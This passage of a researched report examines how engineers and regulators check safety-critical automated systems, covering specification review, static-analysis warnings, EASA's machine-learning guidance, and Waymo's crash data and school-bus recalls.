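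The routes suggest why the exercise had so little effect. When the rules were invalid, participants who wrongly called them valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but finding three winning routes does not rule out a losing one. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or testing lawyers and auditors, who look for loopholes professionally.

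Improving the notation has also had mixed results. Translating whole formulas into English made no measurable difference in Siu and colleagues' experiment. But Greenman and colleagues found that students misunderstood an operator called "after" because of the word's everyday meaning, and renaming it "next_state" seemed to help. Prasad and colleagues have since built an automated tutor that targets the known misconceptions. Training and notation can remove particular mistakes, but in the experiments so far, neither has been enough for one reader working alone to check a specification reliably.

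### Examples, restatements and counterexamples

Another approach is to ask the engineer an easier question. Most people find it easier to decide whether a light that flashed twice is acceptable than to work out whether a formula permits it. The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) learns a formula from a person who only labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that displays examples of what an STL formula allows, so its writer can compare them with what they meant. The researchers used it to turn dangerous traffic situations from a road safety standard into formulas. Their impression was that it helped even though they had a background in logic, but they did not measure this. The examples have to include the awkward cases,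 or the reader may approve a bad formula after seeing only good behaviour.

A program can also restate the specification in plain English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. The first model receives only the formal specification and describes what it guarantees. If it also saw the original request, it might describe what the writer wanted instead. The second model compares the description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification had a wrong index. The first model described a result containing all elements "except the last one", and the second reported the mismatch.

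Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications. Its score, the average of the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught, was between 88 and 93 percent, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw both the request and the specification and had the same hints scored between 83 and 89 percent. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In one language, the share of faulty specifications caught fell from 96 to 88 percent, and missing more faults to avoid false alarms could be a bad choice for a safety-critical system. In a version where the second model also saw the specification, the benefit disappeared when that model was the strongest one tested.

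No people judged the restatements, so we don't know whether they would help engineers catch more errors. Siu and colleagues' English format did not help, but it translated the formula piece by piece, whereas *claimcheck* summarises what the whole specification guarantees. Another project, *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), plans to compare how well software engineers read the same specifications in two formal languages they have not used before, but it has not yet measured any benefit for human readers.

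Counterexamples are a third aid, and 10 of the 29 people interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) singled them out as useful. One interviewee called specifications "harder to understand than the code". A counterexample for an ACAS Xu network is only five numbers, which an engineer can picture as two aircraft. Counterexamples for ordinary software can be much longer, and *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a widely used program verifier, describes some with hundreds of steps, full of variables that the verifier introduced. It calls them effectively opaque to engineers without special training and proposes displays that hide the irrelevant steps. *Why does it fail?* (2026) proposes describing the failure in the terms of the application, such as the tracks and signals of a particular railway. A signalling engineer could then recognise the dangerous situation without knowing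 how the verifier found it.

### When and where a warning arrives

An engineer may understand a warning and still ignore it. Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and warn of likely bugs. At Facebook, the fix rate was 0 percent when engineers received these warnings as a list, separate from their normal work, and 70 percent when the tool commented on a code change while colleagues were reviewing it.

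*Continuous Reasoning*, a blog post about a related Facebook paper, gives two reasons why engineers ignored the list of bugs from an overnight run of a tool called Infer. An engineer who had moved on to other work would have had to stop and recall code from the week before, and it was hard to work out who should fix each bug. During code review, it is clear who wrote the change, and that engineer still has the code in mind. The fix is probably easier too, since other code does not yet depend on the mistake.

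This was a change at a working company, not a controlled experiment. According to the blog post, the overnight list came from an earlier version of Infer, so improvements to the tool may explain part of the difference. The fix rate also counts only the warnings the tool gave, so a tool that missed most bugs could still have a high fix rate.

The best time to show a warning also depends on who reads it. Facebook sends security warnings to a security engineer on duty, who can comment on the code change before it is finished. Most programmers would find these warnings harder to judge.

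False alarms waste engineers' time. If a warning takes ten minutes to check, an engineer spends about 11 minutes per real bug when nine out of ten warnings are real, and 100 minutes when only one in ten is. After nine false alarms, the engineer may dismiss the tenth warning without reading it. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019), about a tool that looks for security problems, describes one precaution. A security engineer examines the first results of each new rule and suggests ways to remove false alarms, and the rule runs on every code change only once it is precise enough. But while an imprecise rule is held back, engineers may miss real problems it would have caught. Google also tries to reduce the time its developers spend on warnings and tracks how well its tools perform.

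### Deciding whether a trained model is ready

A warning about source code usually points to a particular line. A test result for a learned model shows which answers were wrong, but the cause could be the labels, the choice of training images or the design of the network. Engineers must also look for failures the test did not cover.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about a hypothetical model that tells blind people which room they are in. An intern had trained it on pictures from the web, and the participants had to decide whether the company could deploy it. They received its accuracy, a table showing which rooms it mistook for others, and some example images. The researchers had planted several problems. For instance, the web pictures were bright and professional, while the users would take their own photographs at home. Some images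 suggested that the model relied on irrelevant objects, such as stools in a kitchen.

Most participants began with the errors in the table. Only two mentioned that photographs in use might differ from the training images, for example in brightness, and only six worried about cases where the model would be confidently wrong. Among those with moderate or long experience of image models, three-quarters discussed searching for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them. Some of the others thought that representative training data would solve the problem, but the intern's images were plainly not representative.

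Participants could also use explanation tools, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. These maps can show, for example, that a model recognises kitchens by the stools in them. Some participants, however, judged a model by the overall shape of a few maps, and one stopped looking at them once accuracy reached 99.9 percent. A clear map can also give false reassurance. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on AI explanations, which found that people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

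The participants disagreed about when to stop testing. Some wanted the highest accuracy they could get, while others left the decision to the business or to experts in the field. None had a precise way to judge how severe each failure was or which trade-offs between failures were acceptable. An assurance level would have settled some of these questions in advance. The interviews lasted only about an hour, and Balayn and colleagues deliberately kept the task vague to see what people would do unprompted. With colleagues and written requirements at work, the same practitioners might find more problems.

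Many teams continue testing after release. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use, including chatbots and software for autonomous vehicles. Many of them released a new model first to a small fraction of users and then to larger fractions. At each stage they asked product managers and experts in the field for feedback, and they kept several test sets up to date to cover important groups of users.

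Releasing a system to a few users first can find failures that no earlier test covered, but those users bear the risk. Shankar and colleagues note that a team can try out an advertising system this way, while some other applications need extensive simulation first. After release, the engineers relied on automatic alerts about the incoming data and on colleagues who took turns responding. Some described alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

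## European aviation rules: evidence scaled to severity and to the human's role

The practitioners who judged the room-recognition model disagreed about when to stop testing. Aircraft engineers decide much of this before they start, by setting an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do. For systems that learn from data, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added a second scale for how far the system takes over decisions from a pilot or air traffic controller. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), which is guidance for companies and not yet law, sets out both scales.

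### From severity to assurance level

Engineers first list the ways each aircraft function could fail, and sort the failures by how severe their effects would be. The severity then determines the design assurance level, from A, the strictest, to D. A fifth level, E, is for failures that do not affect safety.

| Severity | Typical effect | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | A |
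| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | B |
| Major | Clearly reduced safety margins, or a much higher workload for the crew | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D |

The worse the failure, the rarer it must be. On a large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so no flight test could demonstrate such a rate.

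EASA notes that aviation safety assessments do not give software a failure rate. Instead, as in IEC 61508, a higher level requires stricter development and checking. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists objectives, such as having tests that cover every requirement. Level A has more objectives than level D, and someone other than the author must check more of them. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to the whole function, and confidence in its software comes from how engineers developed it.

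These methods suit written code better than neural networks, so EASA has added learning assurance. This is a series of planned steps meant to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component will perform well enough on new data. The team defines the operating domain, collects data that represent it and keeps the test data separate. It also checks that small changes to the inputs or the training data do not cause large changes in the results.

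EASA acknowledges that companies still have no accepted method for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest assurance levels, such as calculating a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The agency has kept the standard and restricted the uses of learned components. At first, it will accept no learned components at level A or B, and it will accept those that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. Designers can often lower the required level by adding an independent second component, but EASA does not allow this for the learned parts. The model must also stay frozen after approval. These limits would probably exclude a network like the ACAS Xu prototype, whose bad advice could contribute to a collision. EASA says the high standards are already pushing some companies towards AI based on explicit knowledge instead of learning.

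### The system's authority

The second scale describes who decides and who acts. The examples in the table are EASA's own.

| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A better display of nearby traffic |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | A suggested diversion |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Setting up the aircraft for landing |
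| 2B | Takes some decisions and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the user can step in after an alert | Limited | One person on the ground supervising several drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | No user | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0. This level covers programs that gather and analyse information without a direct user or any link to a decision.

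A system's most advanced capability determines its level, even if pilots mostly use the simpler functions. A company that is unsure which of two levels applies must assume the higher one.

The scales for severity and for the human's role are largely independent. A Level 1A display only shows information, but it may still be safety-critical if pilots steer by it. A hypothetical Level 2A program that adjusts the cabin temperature acts on its own, but its errors would do little harm. Classifying systems only by severity would miss that a pilot who reads a display needs different information from one who supervises an automatic action.

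### How the demands grow

Issue 02 has about 130 objectives, and a proportionality table grades each by assurance level and AI level. Depending on the assurance level, a company must meet the objective and have the work independently checked, must meet it but doesn't need an independent check, or may decide for itself whether to meet it. The AI level determines whether the objective applies. Some objectives apply from Level 1A, others only from 1B, 2A or 2B.

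Some of EASA's requirements, such as explanations for pilots, depend on the AI level. At Level 1A, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient, because the pilot uses the new display much like an old one. From Level 1B, the pilot needs some explanation to judge whether a suggested diversion makes sense. Level 2B adds objectives for teamwork. For instance, the virtual co-pilot must share its assessment of the situation with the pilot, detect when the pilot makes a poor decision under time pressure, and give a warning.

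Explanations for developers are necessary at every AI level, and the requirements for them depend mainly on severity. A third kind of objective is to determine whether the system needs an extra layer of protection because nobody can fully explain or verify the network. This protection might be a monitor that switches to a conventional backup when the network's output looks wrong. A system is more likely to need it as either severity or the system's authority increases. But EASA does not let a company use such a backup to make up for gaps in its safety assessment.

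### Explanations for investigators and for pilots

Nineteen of the objectives concern explanations. The first nine, EXP-01 to EXP-09, are for developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want to know in detail how the system works and where it fails. The other ten, EXP-10 to EXP-19, are for people such as pilots and controllers, who have to decide whether to act on the system's output. Both groups can use the same measurement in different ways.

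| | For developers and investigators | For pilots and controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | The system calculates it, checks it against a set limit and records the result | Training and instructions include what to do when confidence is low |
| Operating domain | The system checks whether its inputs are within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed | The user learns of unsafe conditions in time to correct them |
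| Timing | Mostly afterwards, from recorded data | Before, during or after an action, depending on its urgency and effects |

A pilot may need an explanation before the system acts. For example, the system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. But EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time during an emergency, since the pilot would have no time to take in the explanation. Pilots must then rely on what they learned about the system in training.

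The amount of detail is also a compromise, because a long explanation takes attention away from flying and a short one may leave the pilot unsure what the system is doing. EASA suggests adjusting the detail to the pilot's experience, the urgency of the situation and the pilot's trust in the system, since someone who trusts it might accept a shorter explanation. Trust is a doubtful guide, because the pilots who trust the system most may be the most likely to miss an error, and they would get the least information for spotting it. In another objective, EASA asks companies to ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating overreliance. The aim is sensible, but a trial with a limited number of pilots could only show that the risk is small.

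Investigators need a record that survives an accident. Recording must start automatically, and on an aircraft the memory must withstand a crash. The record should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find the point where cooperation between pilot and system broke down. This may require recording the crew's voices or images of their actions.

### A landing aid at two levels

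One worked example in Issue 02 is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean, intended for private and other light aircraft in daylight and good visibility. A camera on the nose photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and how far it is from the planned approach path.

For the display version, the operating domain includes the aircraft's altitude, its distance from the runway, the weather, the time of day, and the brightness and contrast of the picture. People marked the runway corners in each training image, and reviewers checked samples of their work. The developers made sure that some test images showed runways not used in training, since a network might otherwise score well by recognising familiar places. A separate group prepared the test images, and the developers had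 no access to them. Saliency maps helped show whether the network relied on something irrelevant, such as objects beside a particular runway.

The pilot sees an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked on it. The system is designed to give accurate guidance if the marks are in the right place, so a pilot can check the network's output by looking, without understanding neural networks or reading a test report. The guidance switches off if the picture is too unlike the training data or the system estimates that its uncertainty is high.

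EASA classifies this version as Level 1A because it only adds information and the pilot still flies the approach. Its errors could still contribute to a hazardous failure. On a large aircraft, that severity would normally require assurance level B, which the agency does not yet accept for learned components. The rules for light aircraft can allow a lower assurance level for the same severity. The example is not a complete certification case, because the teams did not write out all the requirements and the flight tests used computer hardware without aviation certification.

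EASA expects that a version of the same network that guides an autopilot would probably be Level 2 or higher, and that the company would have to consider more severe failures. The agency does not work through this version in detail, but some consequences follow from the rules. A wrong estimate on the display does harm only if the pilot follows it, whereas a wrong estimate sent to the autopilot moves the aircraft unless the pilot steps in.

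The pilot must then be able to watch and override every action, for example by breaking off a landing that the system would continue. The marked corners would still help, but only if the pilot kept looking at them, and close to the ground there may be too little time to notice a misplaced corner and react. Switching off when uncertain is also less safe in this version, because the pilot has been supervising and must suddenly take over the landing, while a pilot who was already steering would only lose a convenience. The company would need evidence that pilots can take over in time, which accuracy figures for the network would not provide, even if both versions used the same network.

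### When a tool needs no qualification

Companies also use AI on the ground, for example to search X-ray images of aircraft parts for damage. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA proposes that the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is reasonable because an error that someone reliably catches does no harm. However, EASA does not define "fully" or "independently" in the paper, and the exemption depends on what these words mean.

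Suppose a tool examines 10,000 X-ray images of parts, 100 of which show a crack. It flags 95 of the cracked parts, misses 5 and also flags 200 sound parts. If an inspector checks only the 295 flagged images, all 5 missed cracks get through, because nobody checks the "no damage" results, where errors are more dangerous. Verifying every result would mean examining all 10,000 images, about 34 times as many.

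The check must also be independent. An inspector who examines every image without knowing the tool's answer and misses 10 percent of cracks would miss, on average, half a crack out of the 5 that the tool missed, if her errors are unrelated to the tool's. If those 5 cracks are faint, she might miss 3. She could miss more if she sees "no damage" on the screen before she looks, because of automation bias. To claim the exemption, a company should be able to show that the inspector examines every output, judges it before seeing the tool's answer, has enough time and catches the errors that this particular tool makes. A tool that needs such a thorough check saves little inspection time, so companies may be tempted to accept a weaker check.

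The exemption is more useful when an output is difficult to produce but easy to check. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes a project in which an AI system wrote a program that draws part of a wing's internal structure, and the result passed 23 automatic checks. Such checks avoid an inspector's fatigue and growing trust in the tool, but they cover only what the engineers have written down. At a later step, the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the results did not pass automatically and an engineer had to judge them. This was a single case study by one researcher, but it illustrates how a project can set rules in advance for what happens when evidence is missing. Tan also points out that a record of a person accepting an output does not establish that the output is correct.

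The same problem can occur in the cockpit. In one Level 1B example from EASA's Issue 02, a program listens to air traffic control and suggests the radio frequency the controller has named. The pilot must check the suggestion before tuning the radio. The program is meant to help when the audio is poor, but the pilot has heard the same audio, so the check is not fully independent. Asking the controller to repeat the frequency would be a more independent check. EASA notes a risk of complacency and overreliance in this example. Its conference paper warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough on its own, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

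### The AI Act and the unfinished rules

Part of the legal basis is the European Union's AI Act, whose Chapter III, Section 2 contains the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Three of its articles closely match the themes of EASA's guidance:

- Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias.
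- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must declare the accuracy.

These requirements reach aircraft indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk obligations, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The progress of the aviation rules probably matters more to an aircraft maker than either date.

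Those rules are still unfinished. The agency published its proposed specifications, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They form a general framework, and a second proposal will connect it to the existing rules for each area of aviation. The agency then published proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026).

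Engineers are also waiting for an industry standard for developing and assuring learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It should provide some of the accepted methods that companies still lack. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of the European standards group working on it, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on human factors has the same status and target date, and supporting information for the standard is due by the middle of 2027. For the first applications, EASA plans to set special conditions for each project.

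### What pilots object to

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that might seem to give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Halldale, a publisher for the aviation training industry, reports this position in *Navigating the Runway*, its article on NPA 2025-07. The position conflicts with Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority, and also seems to rule out the automatic decisions possible at Level 2A. EASA answers that the user at Level 2 can still oversee and override the system and remains accountable.

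The association's position always makes clear who is responsible, but it would not by itself ensure careful checking, because a pilot with full authority can still accept a wrong radio frequency out of habit. The risk with EASA's scheme is that a company counts the pilot's power to override as a safeguard without showing that pilots can use it in time.

The pilots' association also considers "black boxes", systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, unsuitable for safety-critical use. It fears that a system at the edge of its operating domain may stop giving answers, or give a made-up answer without any warning to the pilot. The monitoring objectives address made-up answers if the monitors work, but a system may still stop giving answers. Daedalean's landing aid, for example, deliberately switches off in unfamiliar conditions.

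Another dispute concerns detailed recordings of how crews use these systems. Investigators and developers need them, but the association wants pilots to give collective consent and wants to prevent punitive or commercial use of the data. The regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, describes the proposed framework in the same article without objecting to it. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says the agency does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and he advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

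## Driverless cars: how many miles count as evidence

Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, while European aviation may wait until 2035 for systems that share a pilot's authority. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is one of the few operators that publish their mileage. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, enough to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the harm is and on whether the software and driving conditions stayed the same.

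### How far a car must drive without a failure

Suppose a car has a small probability p of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn). A long run without a failure is evidence of a low p, because a car with a high p would probably not have managed it. Statisticians often ask for 95 percent confidence, which here means that a car with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. This gives

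e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p, or about 3 ÷ p.

Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage needed on American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

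The same formula covers other kinds of failure:

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Distance or time without any failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (the human rate) | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (the human rate) | 275 million miles |
| Less than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

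In about two months, the hundred test cars could drive far enough to support a claim about injuries, but road testing can hardly support one about deaths. Even 275 million miles may not be enough. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that far without a death, and after one death it would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the hundred cars.

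Flight tests cannot demonstrate that a program meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target, and neither can running many copies of it at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times as strict as the target in the last row of the table. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

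Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They used data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over five successive repairs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

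All these calculations assume that the software and the driving conditions do not change. If engineers update the software after 200 million miles, the miles already driven no longer count in the formula. The engineers can argue that those miles are still evidence because most of the program is the same, but that is an engineering judgment, and the new part may be the one that fails. Miles driven in Phoenix also provide little evidence about driving in snow.

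### What a developer argues before launch

Developers therefore also need evidence about the engineering. ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, grades each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Together, the three grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. A hazard with the highest grade in all three gets level D, the strictest, and each step down in any grade lowers the level by one. A steering failure at motorway speed would normally be level D. In a car without a driver, engineers can rarely justify a lower level by arguing that someone at the wheel would step in.

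A driverless car can also do harm when nothing in it is broken, for example by misjudging what a cyclist will do. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle and its use. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. It lists hazards and common mistakes in safety arguments, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it does not apply. The developer must also have the case independently assessed and, after launch, track measurements that would reveal a false assumption.

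Waymo outlined its safety case in *Building a credible case for safety*. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) then described how the company approves a new software release. Reviewers use twelve criteria. Some concern the development process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and tested each requirement, and others concern how the cars are likely to drive. In simulated emergencies caused by other road users, the software has to compare well with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger. Analysts also predict the crash rate from road tests, past operations and simulations, and compare it with a human rate. Separate criteria cover traffic rules, unnecessary stops and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists.

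The expert in charge of each method writes a report, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board can approve a release with limits, by introducing the software gradually, capping the miles the fleet may drive, or allowing more miles in some cities than in others. A cap limits the harm if the prediction was wrong.

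Outsiders can see from this what Waymo measures, but not how well a release must do, because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measurements to use. No formula combines the criteria, and a single bad result seldom decides the outcome. The specialists who write the safety case are independent of the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks their work, but all of them are internal to Waymo.

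### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. The crash data comes from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

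| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes for each row, about 3, 183 and 80. They allow for chance variation in those counts, but not for errors in the human rates.

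Those rates come from police reports of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, because Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in both cities but the human rate is almost three times as high in San Francisco.

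The fleet has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. This does not complete their test, which requires one unchanged system and no deaths, and their figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles applies to all American roads. Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases, driven on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and it also has too few freeway miles for a comparison. It had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had about 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

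### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people should report to the police. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figure, but it also covers milder crashes.

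One objection is that driverless cars are often empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang found nobody on board in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving a driverless car and 66 percent of those involving a human driver. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit. But an empty taxi on its way to a customer adds traffic without transporting anyone, and a per-mile comparison counts that distance in Waymo's favour.

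Jang's study needs no mileage data, so it covers all American operators. It compares the types of crashes, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts, and this revealed a problem with the accounts. The contact data showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them from the text. People who rely on the operators' descriptions may make the same mistake.

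Which human drivers to compare with is also debatable. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's traffic. It also cites an insurance study it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models. That largely answers the objection that the benchmark includes older cars. But no public data exist on the mileage of sober drivers or of human taxi drivers, so Waymo's crash rate cannot be compared with theirs.

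### The school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing, but the school district in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. In one of them, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

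In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The software has a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, engineers changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this before the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

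The crash statistics could not reveal this fault, because they do not include cases where a car passes a bus without hitting anyone. Even if the fault had caused collisions, one release would not have driven enough miles to detect a moderate increase in deaths. The faulty version was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles at the fleet's pace of 2 million a week. That distance without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the national average. Waymo's own monitoring, a news crew and cameras on the buses recorded the individual incidents that revealed the fault.

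Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district reported five more cases that month, after the first updates, and asked the company to stop driving during school travel hours until it had solved the problem. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

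On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the incident. The human check introduced the error, since the car had been waiting as it should. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice, but such an audit does not measure how often the assistants answer correctly. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

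The problem may not be solved. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the violations happened after Waymo reported the correction complete. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB investigation is also still open.

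Waymo issued two other recalls in 2026. In May, it recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for most of the miles in Waymo's comparison. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather until it had a permanent fix, which narrowed the operating domain. In June, it recalled 3,871 systems that might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's records, Waymo had already restricted freeway driving and began to lift that restriction on 25 June.

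Under the scheme in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), a low overall crash rate cannot make up for breaking a fixed rule. Testers apply these rules first, and a car that breaks one fails without any further assessment of risk. If stopping for school buses were such a rule, a car that didn't stop for one would fail however few crashes it had elsewhere. Waymo also tests compliance with traffic rules, but its board weighs the results together with the other criteria.

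### What "fewer crashes than human drivers" tells people

When the Texas television station KSAT asked about Waymo cars not stopping for school buses, the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo has "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). He also said that the corrected software was better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The pedestrian figure doesn't support that claim. Supporting it would require comparing how often Waymo cars and human drivers illegally pass a school bus, per stopped bus they meet.

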